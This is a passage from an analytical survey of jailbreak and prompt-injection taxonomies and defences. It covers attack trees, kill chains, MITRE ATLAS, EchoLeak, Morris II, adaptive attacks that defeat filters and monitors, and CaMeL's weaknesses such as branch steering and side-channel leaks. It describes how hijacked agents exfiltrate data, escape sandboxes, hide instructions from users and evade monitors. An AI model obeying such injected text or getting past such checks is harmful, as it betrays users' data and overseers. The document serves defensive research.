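
The natural test is to choose a cutoff date, build a vocabulary from attacks published before it, and see how many later attacks the vocabulary can describe. The definitions have to stay fixed after the cutoff, because otherwise someone who has seen a new attack could stretch an old definition to include it.

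Even then, a vague vocabulary would pass too easily. An entry such as "misleading context" covers nearly every jailbreak, including those that use a new mechanism. In a stricter test, someone who hasn't seen a new attack would rebuild it from a description written only in old primitives, and testers would compare the success rates of the two versions on the same model. If the rebuilt attack did about as well, the old primitives would be enough to describe the original. If the original succeeded often and the rebuilt one failed, the description would have left out something important.

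An attack would count against the hypothesis if it worked well, fitted no combination of earlier primitives, and stopped working when testers removed the part that didn't fit. One such attack wouldn't refute the hypothesis, because it is only that new jailbreaks are "largely" recombinations. Researchers would need to set a threshold in advance, such as being able to rebuild at least 80% of new attacks from earlier primitives. If they could rebuild only half, the hypothesis would be wrong as stated.

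In 2023, a vocabulary of role-plays, encodings and persuasive tricks couldn't have described the strings GCG produced. But a vocabulary that also drew on earlier research into image classifiers would have included using gradients to search for harmful inputs. Whether GCG was new therefore depends on which earlier attacks researchers include, and on whether they describe the string or how the attacker found it.

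Crescendo persuades the model gradually, which is an old technique, but it also builds on the model's own earlier answers, which is harder to reduce to single-message primitives.

FAR.AI's results offer some indirect support for the hypothesis. Mostly public techniques, rewritten and recombined, were enough to break two major models in July 2026. Old parts therefore still worked on those models, but this doesn't show where new attacks come from. It is even weaker evidence about Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, where the recombinations failed. A successful attack on the latter two models would be a particularly informative test case.

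### What a grammar leaves out

A grammar only combines the mechanisms it lists, so no amount of random sampling will produce an attack that depends on an unlisted one. A taxonomy can put such an attack under "unclassified", but a generator can't use that entry because the entry contains no instructions for producing text. Someone has to notice the new mechanism elsewhere and write a primitive for it. FAR.AI plans to expand its list of primitives in later versions.

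FAR.AI also leaves out adaptive attacks, mainly because searching against each live model is expensive. It counts an attack as adaptive if the attacker uses the target's answers. If a language model rewrites a prompt once without seeing any answer, the attack is static. The follow-ups are also static, because their wording is the same whatever the model says. Crescendo is adaptive, so the grammar doesn't cover it. FAR.AI notes that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective on the best-defended models, where static ones tend to stop making progress. The test therefore leaves the most uncertainty about the two models with no universal jailbreaks.

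A grammar could describe adaptive attacks if it included rules such as "if the model refuses, change the persona". The attack would then be a procedure that could produce a different conversation each time it was run, so testers would need to record both the procedure and the messages it produced.

FAR.AI's tests also cover only chat, not agents that browse, save files or use other software. All of its input layers belong to a single conversation with one model, and only a follow-up comes later than the rest. The grammar can't describe an attack that plants an instruction in an agent's memory one week and uses it the next, even if every technique in that attack is already on the list.

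## Can attacks be described as a sequence of steps?

FAR.AI's grammar can't describe attacks whose steps are spread over time. Computer security has three older ways to represent multi-step attacks. An attack tree breaks a goal into the things an attacker must do, an attack graph shows the possible routes to the goal, and a kill chain divides an attack into named stages.

### Trees, graphs and kill chains

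Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, popularised attack trees in 1999. The attacker's goal is at the root, and the branches are ways of reaching it. The attacker needs only one branch at an OR node but all of them at an AND node.

Suppose an attacker wants an AI agent to leak its user's files, and has four possible steps:

- a: email an instruction to the user;
- b: put the instruction on a web page that the agent will read;
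- c: make the agent follow the instruction;
- d: have the agent send the files out.

The tree is (a OR b) AND c AND d. Analysts can estimate the effort each step requires, then take the lowest value at an OR node and add the values at an AND node. If steps a to d take 1, 4, 10 and 2 hours, the fastest attack takes 1 + 10 + 2 = 13 hours. Blocking the email (a) raises this only to 16 hours, because the attacker can use the web page (b) instead.

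An attack graph lists what each step needs and what it changes, so it shows which step comes first, unlike a plain AND node. Sheyner and colleagues showed in 2002 how a program could generate these graphs from a model of a network and the actions available to an attacker.

| Step | What must be true before | What is true after |
|---|---|---|
| a | The agent reads the user's email | The instruction is in the agent's input |
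| b | The agent visits the page | The instruction is in the agent's input |
| c | The instruction is in the agent's input | The agent is working for the attacker |
| d | The agent is working for the attacker and can send data out | The attacker has the files |

There are two paths, a → c → d and b → c → d. If the defender blocks a, the path through b remains. If the defender blocks c, no path is left. A step that every path needs is a chokepoint, and here the chokepoints are the steps that both paths share:

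{a, c, d} ∩ {b, c, d} = {c, d}.

Counting how often attackers use a step doesn't show whether it is a chokepoint that every route must pass through. Even if nine out of ten recorded attacks arrived by email, blocking email would still leave the web page as a way in. Identifying a chokepoint also requires a complete attack graph, since a newly discovered route could go around it. Complete graphs get large quickly because a system described by n yes-or-no facts can be in up to 2ⁿ states, which is more than a million for twenty facts.

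A kill chain is much simpler. The best-known version, which the defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011, has seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponisation, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. Because every attack gets the same list of stages, attacks are easy to compare. But both paths in the example would have the same stages, so the kill chain wouldn't show that the attacker has two ways in.

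### How ATLAS and Attack Flow record order

ATLAS keeps its tactics and techniques separate from its case studies, which cover individual incidents and demonstrations. The case studies contain procedure steps, and MITRE ATLAS's *October 2021* (2021) says that the technique pages began to show examples from those steps.

The ATLAS matrix arranges the techniques in columns by tactic. An analyst can highlight the techniques an attacker used, but the result is only a set of labels. For the four-step example, the labels would not show that the email and the web page are alternatives, or that the leak depends on the agent following the instruction.

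Defenders typically track one action at a time, although adversaries usually carry out several in sequence, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Attack Flow v3* (2022). MITRE's Attack Flow project fills this gap with a data format for these sequences, a set of examples and a tool for drawing them. A flow connects actions with conditions and decision points (Cunningham and Robbins, *Attack Flow*, 2026).

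The conditions work much like the preconditions in an attack graph, but an incident responder draws a flow to show what happened in one intrusion, so it may omit routes that the attacker could have taken but didn't. *Turn Your Threat Model to Supermodel with ATT&CK* (Schechter, 2024) argues that security teams need a repeatable way to combine the techniques in threat reports with the hypothetical behaviour in models such as attack trees.

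MITRE Engenuity's *Purple Teaming with Attack Flow*, slides on exercises in which attackers and defenders work together, advises teams to focus on chokepoints and the start of the flow instead of defending against every technique. A chokepoint may come later in the flow, however. Stopping an attack early prevents everything that follows, but in the example the early steps are the easiest for an attacker to replace.

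### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that carries out tasks on its users' own systems without continuous supervision. MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four OpenClaw cases on February 9, 2026:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 25 | A researcher found hundreds of control interfaces exposed on the internet, read stored credentials, and used the chat interface to gain full control of the container the agent ran in. |
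| January 26 | Researchers put a poisoned add-on, or "skill", in a public registry. A hidden prompt in it could run code on the user's system. |
| February 1 | A researcher showed that one click on a malicious link could change the agent's settings, turn off user confirmation, escape the sandbox and run commands on the computer. |
| February 3 | Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer used a web page to make the agent run a tool and plant instructions in its future system prompts. The attacker could then send it new commands. |

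MITRE mapped the cases to techniques under nine tactics, from initial access to impact, and reported seven new techniques that it called unique to OpenClaw. But it rated every technique as already demonstrated or realized elsewhere, so "unique" probably refers to OpenClaw's particular weaknesses.

According to MITRE, the common techniques included direct and indirect prompt injection, invoking the agent's tools, and changing the agent's configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, writes that the team "deduced chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on". But MITRE chose the techniques by how frequently they appeared, which doesn't establish that every attack needs them. In its summary of the one-click attack, for instance, the attacker changes the settings through a forged web request, with no prompt injection, so a perfect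 defence against prompt injection might leave that route open.

Four cases are also too few to reveal every route, so the investigation is better evidence about which techniques to examine first than about which ones to block to stop all attacks. Even prioritizing techniques this way has a practical problem, because MITRE listed the mitigations for one of the common ones, changing the agent's configuration, as still under investigation.

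### The promptware kill chain

Schneier also helped develop a kill chain for language models. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) argue that "prompt injection" has become a catch-all term that hides how much the attacks have changed. They use "promptware" for text, images or audio that make an application's language model behave like malware.

They applied their seven-stage kill chain to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. The last column below shows the number of cases in which they recorded each stage.

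| Stage | What happens | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's instructions enter the model's input through prompt injection | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | A jailbreak gets past the model's restrictions | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The prompt makes the model find out which files, tools and data it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The instructions survive beyond one interaction | 17 |
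| Command and control | The compromised application fetches new instructions from the attacker | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users, applications or devices | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker achieves the goal, such as stealing data or running code | 36 |

In Lockheed Martin's sequence, attackers do their reconnaissance before they break in, but here the prompt triggers it from inside the application. Reconnaissance at this stage is useful when an attacker plants instructions on a web page without knowing which applications will read the page. Attackers who design a prompt for one known product can skip it, which probably explains why the stage appears only once.

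Persistence takes two main forms. Instructions in an email or document become active again only when the application retrieves that item, while instructions in the application's long-term memory enter every later conversation. Command and control requires both persistence and an application that can fetch untrusted material from the internet. In the ChatGPT ZombAI demonstration of October 2024, for example, a researcher planted a memory that made ChatGPT repeatedly check a web page for new commands.

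The Morris II worm, which researchers demonstrated in March 2024, reached five stages. It entered an AI email assistant through a message, used a role-play jailbreak, stayed in the email database, stole data, and copied itself into outgoing messages, which could infect other people's assistants.

### Did prompt injections gain more steps?

Brodt and colleagues report that attacks grew from two or three stages in 2023 to as many as five later on.

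| Period | Cases | Four or more stages | Average number of stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 (58%) | 3.8 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 (71%) | 4.0 |

In the paper's case-by-case table, 22 attacks have at least four stages, although the abstract gives at least 21 and the introduction at least 15. No attack reached six or seven stages.

Most of the increase came between 2023 and 2024, and the first period has only three cases. The later rise from 58% to 71% could easily be chance. The researchers also chose prominent cases, and a complicated new attack is more likely to become prominent than another simple one. So the data show that multi-stage attacks work on real products, but are weaker evidence of how common they are.

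The number of stages also depends on how persistence is defined. In nine cases, a malicious item persists by waiting in a mailbox, calendar or other data store until the application retrieves it, as happens in many indirect prompt injections, including fairly simple ones. Without those nine, the number of cases with four or more stages falls from 22 to 17, with none in 2023, 5 of 12 in 2024 and 12 of 21 afterwards. The increase remains, but part of it comes from applications searching more of their users' data.

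A longer chain isn't necessarily more harmful. Brodt and colleagues describe an attack on Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, as the first promptware with a real-world financial impact. The attack had only three stages, yet the attacker took $47,000.

### Combinations with ordinary web attacks

Some attacks chain a prompt injection to a conventional weakness in a website. McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu (2025), in *Prompt Injection 2.0*, call these "hybrid" threats and describe three main kinds:

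- Cross-site scripting runs an attacker's script in another person's browser. In a hybrid attack, the language model writes the script as part of its answer.
- Cross-site request forgery makes a user's browser send a request that the user didn't intend. An AI agent can extend this to a series of actions, using its own permissions.
- SQL injection makes a database run unauthorised commands. The attacker asks for the data in ordinary language, and the model writes the database query.

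In a demonstration on DeepSeek's chat website, the prompt contained an encoded script. The model decoded it, the website displayed the answer without checking for scripts, and the browser ran the script. This exposed the token that kept the user logged in. Checks on what users typed didn't help because the website's designers had treated the model's answers as trusted.

McHugh and colleagues classify attacks on three axes: how the instruction arrives, what form the attack takes, and how it spreads or persists. The forms include "hybrid", code injection, and attacks through images or sound. An image that makes a model write a malicious script would fit all three forms, the same problem that a "mixed" category causes elsewhere. The spreading axis lists self-modifying and self-replicating attacks but has no value for an attack that does neither, like the DeepSeek one.

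Brodt and colleagues also include the DeepSeek attack, which they divide into three stages. The final stage contains both the script and the account takeover it made possible, so the kill chain doesn't show that checking the model's output could have separated the two. A flow with a separate action for each could show this.

McHugh and colleagues work for Preamble, a company with a patent on defences against prompt injection. They claim that hybrid attacks systematically evade conventional security tools, but acknowledge that few studies have measured how often the attacks succeed in the wild. Their cases show that such chains are possible on particular products.

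### EchoLeak, step by step

EchoLeak, the vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that an attacker could exploit just by sending an email, shows what information each kind of record keeps. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public on June 11 under the identifier CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

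Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstructed the attack from public information without reproducing it. In general terms, it had four steps:

| Step | Protection | Why the protection failed |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker sends an email containing instructions for Copilot | A classifier that detects prompt injections | The instructions read like a normal business request to a person |
| Copilot retrieves the email while answering the user's question | Limits on mixing outside and internal content | Copilot could use both in the same answer |
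| Copilot puts private data into an outside link | A filter that removes outside links | The filter missed one way of writing a link |
| The user's software loads an image from the link | A list of approved sites | An approved Microsoft service could fetch the outside address |

The email also told Copilot not to mention it, which made the source of the answer harder for the user to spot.

If given a single label, this attack would be called an indirect prompt injection. That label is correct, but it points mainly to the classifier and does not cover links or images.

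A set of labels covers more of an attack than a single label. Reddy and Gujral match the steps to risks on a list from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. The labels include prompt injection, excessive agency (giving an AI system too much freedom to act), insecure output handling and disclosure of sensitive information. From these labels, a defender would know to check several parts of the product, but would not know whether the attack needs all of these weaknesses.

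The attack on Copilot can be described as a chain of steps with one branch. Once the outside link appears in Copilot's answer, the data can leave either when the user clicks the link or when the software automatically loads an image. A stricter list of approved sites blocks only the automatic route. Both routes share the first three steps, so fixing any one of those would stop both versions of the attack.

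Reddy and Gujral's table of defences shows what can go wrong without these dependencies. It rates each defence against each step separately, and marks "provenance gating", which keeps outside content out of internal answers by default, as failing against automatic data theft. But they also write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses emails from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. The second claim makes more sense, because the theft can't happen if Copilot never reads the instruction. They didn't test any of the defences in the table.

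The promptware kill chain divides EchoLeak into four stages that don't match the four failed protections. Brodt and colleagues count the email waiting in the mailbox as persistence. They count Copilot's automatic mixing of outside and internal content as privilege escalation, although they define that stage as jailbreaking. The failures of the link filter and the list of approved sites both fall within a single stage, actions on objective. Someone using these stages to plan repairs would still need the more detailed chain.

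*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar attack, Shadowleak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. Here too, an email contained hidden instructions to find private data and send it out through a web address. OpenAI fixed the problem in August 2025. Mostly the same labels would fit both attacks, but in Shadowleak the research agent sent the final request from OpenAI's side. A company that monitored only its employees' browsers and computers could have missed that request, so a useful chain also has to include which machine carries out each step.

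The same paper reports that Microsoft scored EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The scores differ even though both organizations describe EchoLeak as a leak that an attacker can cause over a network without special access or any action by the user.

### Attacks that skip, repeat or leave the chain

Attackers don't have to follow the fixed order that named stages suggest. Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may skip, merge or overlap stages, and they offer the kill chain as an aid to thinking, "not a rigid taxonomy". Their data support this, since two of the seven stages together appear in only three cases.

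Worms are particularly hard to describe as a sequence because they repeat their steps. When Morris II sends a copy of itself, the last stage for one victim leads to initial access for the next. A graph can represent this with an arrow back to an earlier step, but the partial order in the formal record can't contain a loop. An analyst would have to write out the steps for each new victim or treat the whole cycle as one repeated part.

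The number of stages also depends on where the analyst stops counting. In an attack on Devin, a coding agent, a prompt injection ran code that installed ordinary malware, which provided persistence and command and control. Brodt and colleagues leave out those last two stages because they happened outside the language model, so they count three, while a security team investigating the whole intrusion would count five.

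Recording actions and their dependencies avoids most of these problems, but it takes more work and more evidence. Stages are still useful for roughly comparing many attacks, and they can also show where defences are missing. For example, Brodt and colleagues found no mitigations aimed at reconnaissance, only three for command and control, and only three for lateral movement.

### Do the catalogues keep up?

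A catalogue built from incidents can include an attack only after someone has disclosed it. EchoLeak remained private for about five months while Microsoft worked on a fix. That delay protected users but also kept the attack chain out of public records. Catalogues can also add new techniques in response to incidents. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, explains that the ATLAS technique "AI Service API" came from SesameOp, a backdoor that used an OpenAI service to receive commands.

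The delay can be much shorter once an attack is public. MITRE published the OpenClaw investigation six days after the last of its four cases. ATLAS also includes techniques that have worked only in research, so MITRE can add a technique before criminals use it.

Attacks that move between agents are harder to describe. McHugh and colleagues describe research in which one compromised agent infects others through ordinary messages, which agents usually trust and don't filter. In a matrix, both infections may have the same label, so highlighting "prompt injection" doesn't show that it happened twice or that the first agent attacked the second. A chain can show both if it names the agent at each step and lists the message between them as the channel.

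Later ATLAS releases have narrowed the gap. The number of techniques rose from the 66 that MITRE listed in September 2025 to 84 in November, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. Zenity describes five more from the first update of 2026:

- using an AI service's interface as part of an attack;
- collecting credentials through an agent's tools;
- poisoning the data that those tools supply;
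- luring browsing agents into harmful clicks;
- destroying data through an agent's tools.

Poisoned tool data could cover an attack in which one agent writes a malicious file and another reads it, but it fits less well when agents message each other directly. None of the five techniques is specifically about instructions spreading from agent to agent, and Cunningham and Dotter don't mention such a technique in their summary of the work up to April 2026. They report broader coverage of agents in general, but that doesn't show that MITRE has closed the gap.

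## Does a better taxonomy help defenders?

A catalogue of attacks can be complete and up to date without making anyone safer. A taxonomy might help defenders find gaps in their tests, train defences that also stop unseen attacks, or respond faster when a new attack appears. The evidence differs for each of these possible benefits.

### Finding gaps in testing

A taxonomy can show which kinds of attack a benchmark leaves out, as the 24-cell grid did for HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. But even a benchmark with attacks in every cell could mislead defenders, because a defence that stops those attacks might fail against other attacks of the same kind.

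*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that this is common. The team attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Developers typically test defences with static attacks, or with general attack programs not adjusted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, picking the method that seemed most likely to beat each defence, and also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants.

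| Kind of defence | Success rate of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%; RPO: 96–98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers: 100%; MetaSecAlign: 96%; StruQ: every case tested |
| Filters | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and Model Armor: above 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
| Hidden checks that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | MELON: 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works; Data Sentinel: every case tested |

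AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and a reported 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Circuit breakers had also done well in earlier tests against single-message attacks.

The attackers rarely needed a new kind of attack. Against defences trained on known attacks, the automated attacker mostly imitated system messages, a familiar form of prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with and without the defences that add wording to the prompt. A longer list of categories would therefore not have exposed these failures.

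Each category contains a huge number of variants, and a static test includes only a few. Suppose a defence blocks 99% of the possible wordings of one technique. A tester who sends 50 random wordings has about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of seeing none succeed, and might record the category as covered. An attacker who sends 500 has more than a 99% chance of at least one success, and one who learns from each answer will probably need far fewer attempts.

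A defence can also lead to a new kind of attack. MELON runs the model twice, the second time with a harmless task, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions in both runs. An automated attacker with this information soon found prompts that made the model behave differently in the two runs. Nobody writing a taxonomy before MELON would have had a reason to list that trick.

These success rates are for a determined attacker with a lot of computing power. Some of the attacks on filters also used the filter's confidence score, which a real attacker might not see. Nasr and colleagues say that filters still stop some unsophisticated attacks, and that their results can't be used to rank the defences because each was tested differently. Even so, recording that a defence "passed" a category means little without the number of attempts and whether the attacker could adapt.

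### Training against attacks that arrive over time

Nasr and colleagues argue that training a model on a fixed set of attacks, such as examples from every known category, doesn't make it resist unknown categories. They cite earlier research in which image classifiers became meaningfully robust only when training kept searching for new attacks on the current model, and then only against the kinds of attack included in the search.

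Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, studied image classifiers that face new kinds of attack one after another. The defender at time t knows a set of attacks K(t), which grows with each discovery. The method relies on someone else, such as a research group, to discover each new attack and describe it precisely enough for the defender to train on it. The defender then has a grace period to update the model, during which the researchers tolerate a higher error rate.

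In the main experiment, the classifier trained on four attacks in this order: noise with a limited total size, small spatial distortions, noise with a limit on each pixel, and colour changes. Training on only the newest attack made it less accurate against older ones. Its accuracy against the first type of noise fell from 69.7% to 45.5% after it trained on distortions, and its accuracy against distortions fell from 54.5% to 11.2% after it trained on the pixel-limited noise.

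To reduce forgetting, Dai and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective. The penalty is proportional to the largest distance ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ that the attack can produce, where h(x) is the classifier's list of scores for the possible labels of image x, and x′ is an altered version of the image. They prove that the gap between a model's errors on two attacks is limited by how far each attack can move these scores, plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 after all four attacks. "Worst-case" accuracy counts an image as correct only if none of the four attacks fools the classifier.

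| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update on the newest attack only | 42.3% | 2.5% | 16 hours |
| Update on a sample of all known attacks | 54.4% | 29.4% | 16 hours |
| The same, with the penalty | 58.9% | 34.9% | 27 hours |
| Train from scratch on the worst attack for each image | 54.2% | 37.4% | 61 hours |

Updating with the penalty took less than half as long as training from scratch and gave higher average accuracy but slightly lower worst-case accuracy. On two other image collections, training from scratch did better. Under the worst-case measure, the attacker can also choose only one attack per image, so the measure doesn't cover the mixed attacks that Tramèr and Boneh found to be stronger.

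The penalty also helped against attacks the classifier had never trained on. When the classifier trained only on the original noise, its accuracy against distortions was 2.1% without the penalty and 48.2% with it. The penalty required no information about the distortions or their category. But protection was still far from broad, since in a separate test with 12 kinds of attack, the penalty raised worst-case accuracy from 0.1% to only 5.9%.

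### Responding to a new jailbreak

Defenders who can't prevent every new attack can try to shorten the time for which it works. In Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, the defender sees a few successful jailbreaks and tries to block the whole class. The best method in the study has three steps:

1. Take one successful example of each jailbreaking strategy.
2. Have a language model summarise the strategy and write similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts per strategy.
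3. Train an input filter on these and on harmless requests, and set its threshold so that it refuses no more often than before.

The researchers tried this on three language models with six strategies, including PAIR, Crescendo and ciphers. On average, attack success fell by 99.6% for new attacks that used the same strategies, and by 93.6% for unseen variants of them. Several of the unseen variants were composites, such as one that added an encoding to Crescendo. The filter could therefore handle some new combinations, but the study didn't test it on a strategy outside the original six.

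Peng and colleagues assume that someone reviews the model's answers afterwards and finds the harmful ones. This approach works best when a single failure does little damage, because the attack has to succeed before anyone can respond. The researchers also warn that attackers who know how the system responds might design attacks around it.

Later systems try to automate more of this process. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) flags prompts unlike its training data and learns from them. The paper reports that performance varied by only ±0.4% as the filter learned, so it had little of the forgetting seen in the image classifiers. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a system that watches live traffic for failures of a small filter and has updated the filter over six rounds. It separates jailbreaks with a new form from harmful requests on a topic the filter didn't cover, which is useful because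 the two kinds of failure need different training examples.

*A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (Slater, 2025) goes further by having software write its own rules while the system runs. An input filter starts with no rules. When a prompt gets through, GPT-4o checks the model's answer before the user sees it. If the answer is harmful, GPT-4o blocks it, and GPT-4 Turbo writes a new rule for the filter. The rule blocks prompts that either match a pattern of words or are close in meaning to the original prompt. In effect, an attack counts as new if the existing rules don't stop it.

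An average of 0.27% of harmful requests succeeded across five trials of 520 requests each. Slater acknowledges that the rate is low mainly because of GPT-4o's check on the answers and would stay low without the learned rules. The rules mostly save time and money, because they take about 11–15 milliseconds to apply, while the GPT-4o check takes about a second.

A better measure of learning is how many unseen requests the rules block without GPT-4o's help. After learning from 260 requests, the rules blocked 178 of another 260 (68.5%). But all of these were plain harmful requests with no jailbreak technique, so the test doesn't show whether the rules would block composites. The published examples of rules concern topics such as children and firearms, so the test shows that a rule can carry over to similar topics. The rules also blocked an average of 4.4% of harmless requests. Slater notes that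 an attacker could raise this rate by provoking the system into writing overly broad rules.

| System | What counts as new |
|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | An attack that researchers discover and describe to the defender |
| Peng and colleagues | A jailbreak found by reviewing the model's answers |
| *AdaptiveGuard* | A prompt unlike the training data |
| *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* | A failure in live traffic, either in form or in topic |
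| Slater | A harmful answer to a prompt that the existing rules let through |

None of these systems has to classify an attack in a detailed taxonomy before responding to it. A taxonomy could still help people decide whether 50 alerts describe one new technique or several, but these studies don't measure how much time that would save.

### Did the taxonomy help, or just more varied data?

Training data organised by a taxonomy is usually more varied as well, so an improvement could come from the variety alone. To separate the two, researchers could build three training sets with the same number of examples and the same harmful requests:

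- attacks chosen at random from a large collection;
- attacks chosen to differ as much as possible in their text, without using any categories;
- attacks spread evenly over the categories of a taxonomy.

They would then test the three defences against adaptive attacks from categories that none of the training sets included. If the defence trained on the taxonomy-based set did better than the one trained on the set chosen for varied text, the categories would have helped beyond adding variety.

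The experiments by Peng and colleagues nearly isolate the effect of variety in the training examples. When they generated no extra jailbreaks and repeated the original examples to fill the training set, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time. With the full number of generated jailbreaks, the rate fell to about 1.3%. The training sets were the same size, so the gain came from having more distinct examples. The researchers started with one example per strategy, but they didn't compare this with the same number of examples chosen without regard to strategy.

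In Slater's system, GPT-4o assigns each failure to a category, and GPT-4 Turbo receives that label when it writes a rule. No experiment tests the system without the labels, but more than 80% of failures had the same one, "harmful content", so they probably added little. WildTeaming reports gains from training on recombined tactics, but their cause is also unclear, because recombining tactics makes the data more varied too.

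The GPT-5 detection test in *Guarding the Guardrails* is better evidence of causation, because GPT-5 was given the same conversations with and without the taxonomy. But the test has no false alarm rate, so it can't show that the taxonomy improved accuracy.

### Limiting what an attack can do

All the defences described so far try to stop an attack from fooling the system. The alternative is to assume that some attacks will succeed and limit the damage they can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) states the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any harmful action. If a system achieves this, its defenders don't have to classify the attack or even detect it.

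The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind. Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", explains the design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name.

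1. A "privileged" model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program: open the notes, find the address and the document's name, fetch the document, and send it.
2. An interpreter runs the program. To read the notes, it calls a "quarantined" model, which can't use tools and can only return a value, such as an address.
3. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it.
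4. Before each use of a tool, a policy checks the tags. It might allow the email if the address is trusted, and otherwise ask the user.

An instruction in the notes can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model never reads the notes. But it could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. An earlier design by Willison had the two models but no tags, so it would have sent the document to the attacker. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an ordinary sandbox that permits email has a similar weakness, because an injected prompt can send private data in a plausible message.

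None of the tricks in the hypothetical attack on an agent's memory would expose CaMeL's privileged model to the instruction. The attack could still work if the system saved the instruction in memory and later treated it as trusted.

### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL's security measures reduce the number of tasks it completes. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo, and none of the 629 attacks succeeded. But CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30%), while the paper's own system, SecureClaw, completed 59 (61%). *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed. Both papers promote a competing design, but the second comparison is particularly informative because it runs CaMeL with and without its own checks.

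Some of these drawbacks are hard to avoid. A policy that blocks every address from an untrusted document also blocks Bob's real address. Asking the user solves this, but people who see too many approval requests start to accept them all. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left CaMeL out of one comparison partly because its policies are specific to each benchmark.

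The design is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan for everything the agent might see. These plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 in AgentDojo. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. The researchers also left out the policies on data, because the same click might close a window or delete a file.

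### What CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL guarantees "control-flow integrity", which means the agent uses its tools only in ways that the original plan allows. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), untrusted data can still determine which branch of the plan the agent follows. Foerster and colleagues use the term "branch steering" for attacks that exploit this. For instance, a malicious advertisement might look like a cookie notice because the plan tells the agent to click cookie notices.

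Zingrillo, Foerster and Shumailov (2026) tested branch steering attacks on 101 tasks in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*. The attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against standard agents and 89.5% of the time against agents that separate the two models but have no other protection, so separation alone did little to stop them. The researchers propose an added defence that limits where each branch can send the agent and what the agent can do there.

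CaMeL's tracking of secrets also has gaps. Garby and colleagues describe one in which a program sets a variable to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if an account balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only when the change happens. If the balance is high, the variable stays "yes" and unmarked, so the program can send an email that depends on it. The email's arrival reveals that the balance is high.

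CaMeL has another leak in the part that retries failed programs. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and nothing limits how often an attacker can use this. Fourteen such answers are enough to identify a four-digit PIN, since 2¹⁴ is more than the 10,000 possible PINs.

Combined attacks are a problem for CaMeL too. Damianakis and Psounis note that it depends on a trustworthy user request and correct policies, and that several data flows can be harmful together even when policies permit each one. For example, an agent might be allowed to copy a file into a shared folder and to give a partner access to that folder, but doing both could leak the file. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds that CaMeL can't express rules about the order of actions, such as requiring a review before a payment.

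### Why these designs still need categories

Designers who limit the consequences of an attack still have to classify, because they must decide whom they are defending against, which sources to trust and which actions could do harm. These decisions form a threat model. It can have far fewer categories than a taxonomy of attack techniques because it classifies sources and actions instead. An agent with 20 tools might need about 20 policies, however many ways there are to word an attack.

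A missing category can still leave a serious gap in a defence. The earlier two-model design protected the plan but not the data that passed through it, and the distinction between control flow and data flow made this weakness clear. Similarly, Foerster and colleagues described branch steering as a separate kind of attack in January 2026, and by October there was a benchmark for it and a proposed defence. Two of the three researchers behind the later work had also helped to identify the attack. The new category plausibly led to a better defence, although the same people might have found the defence without naming the attack.

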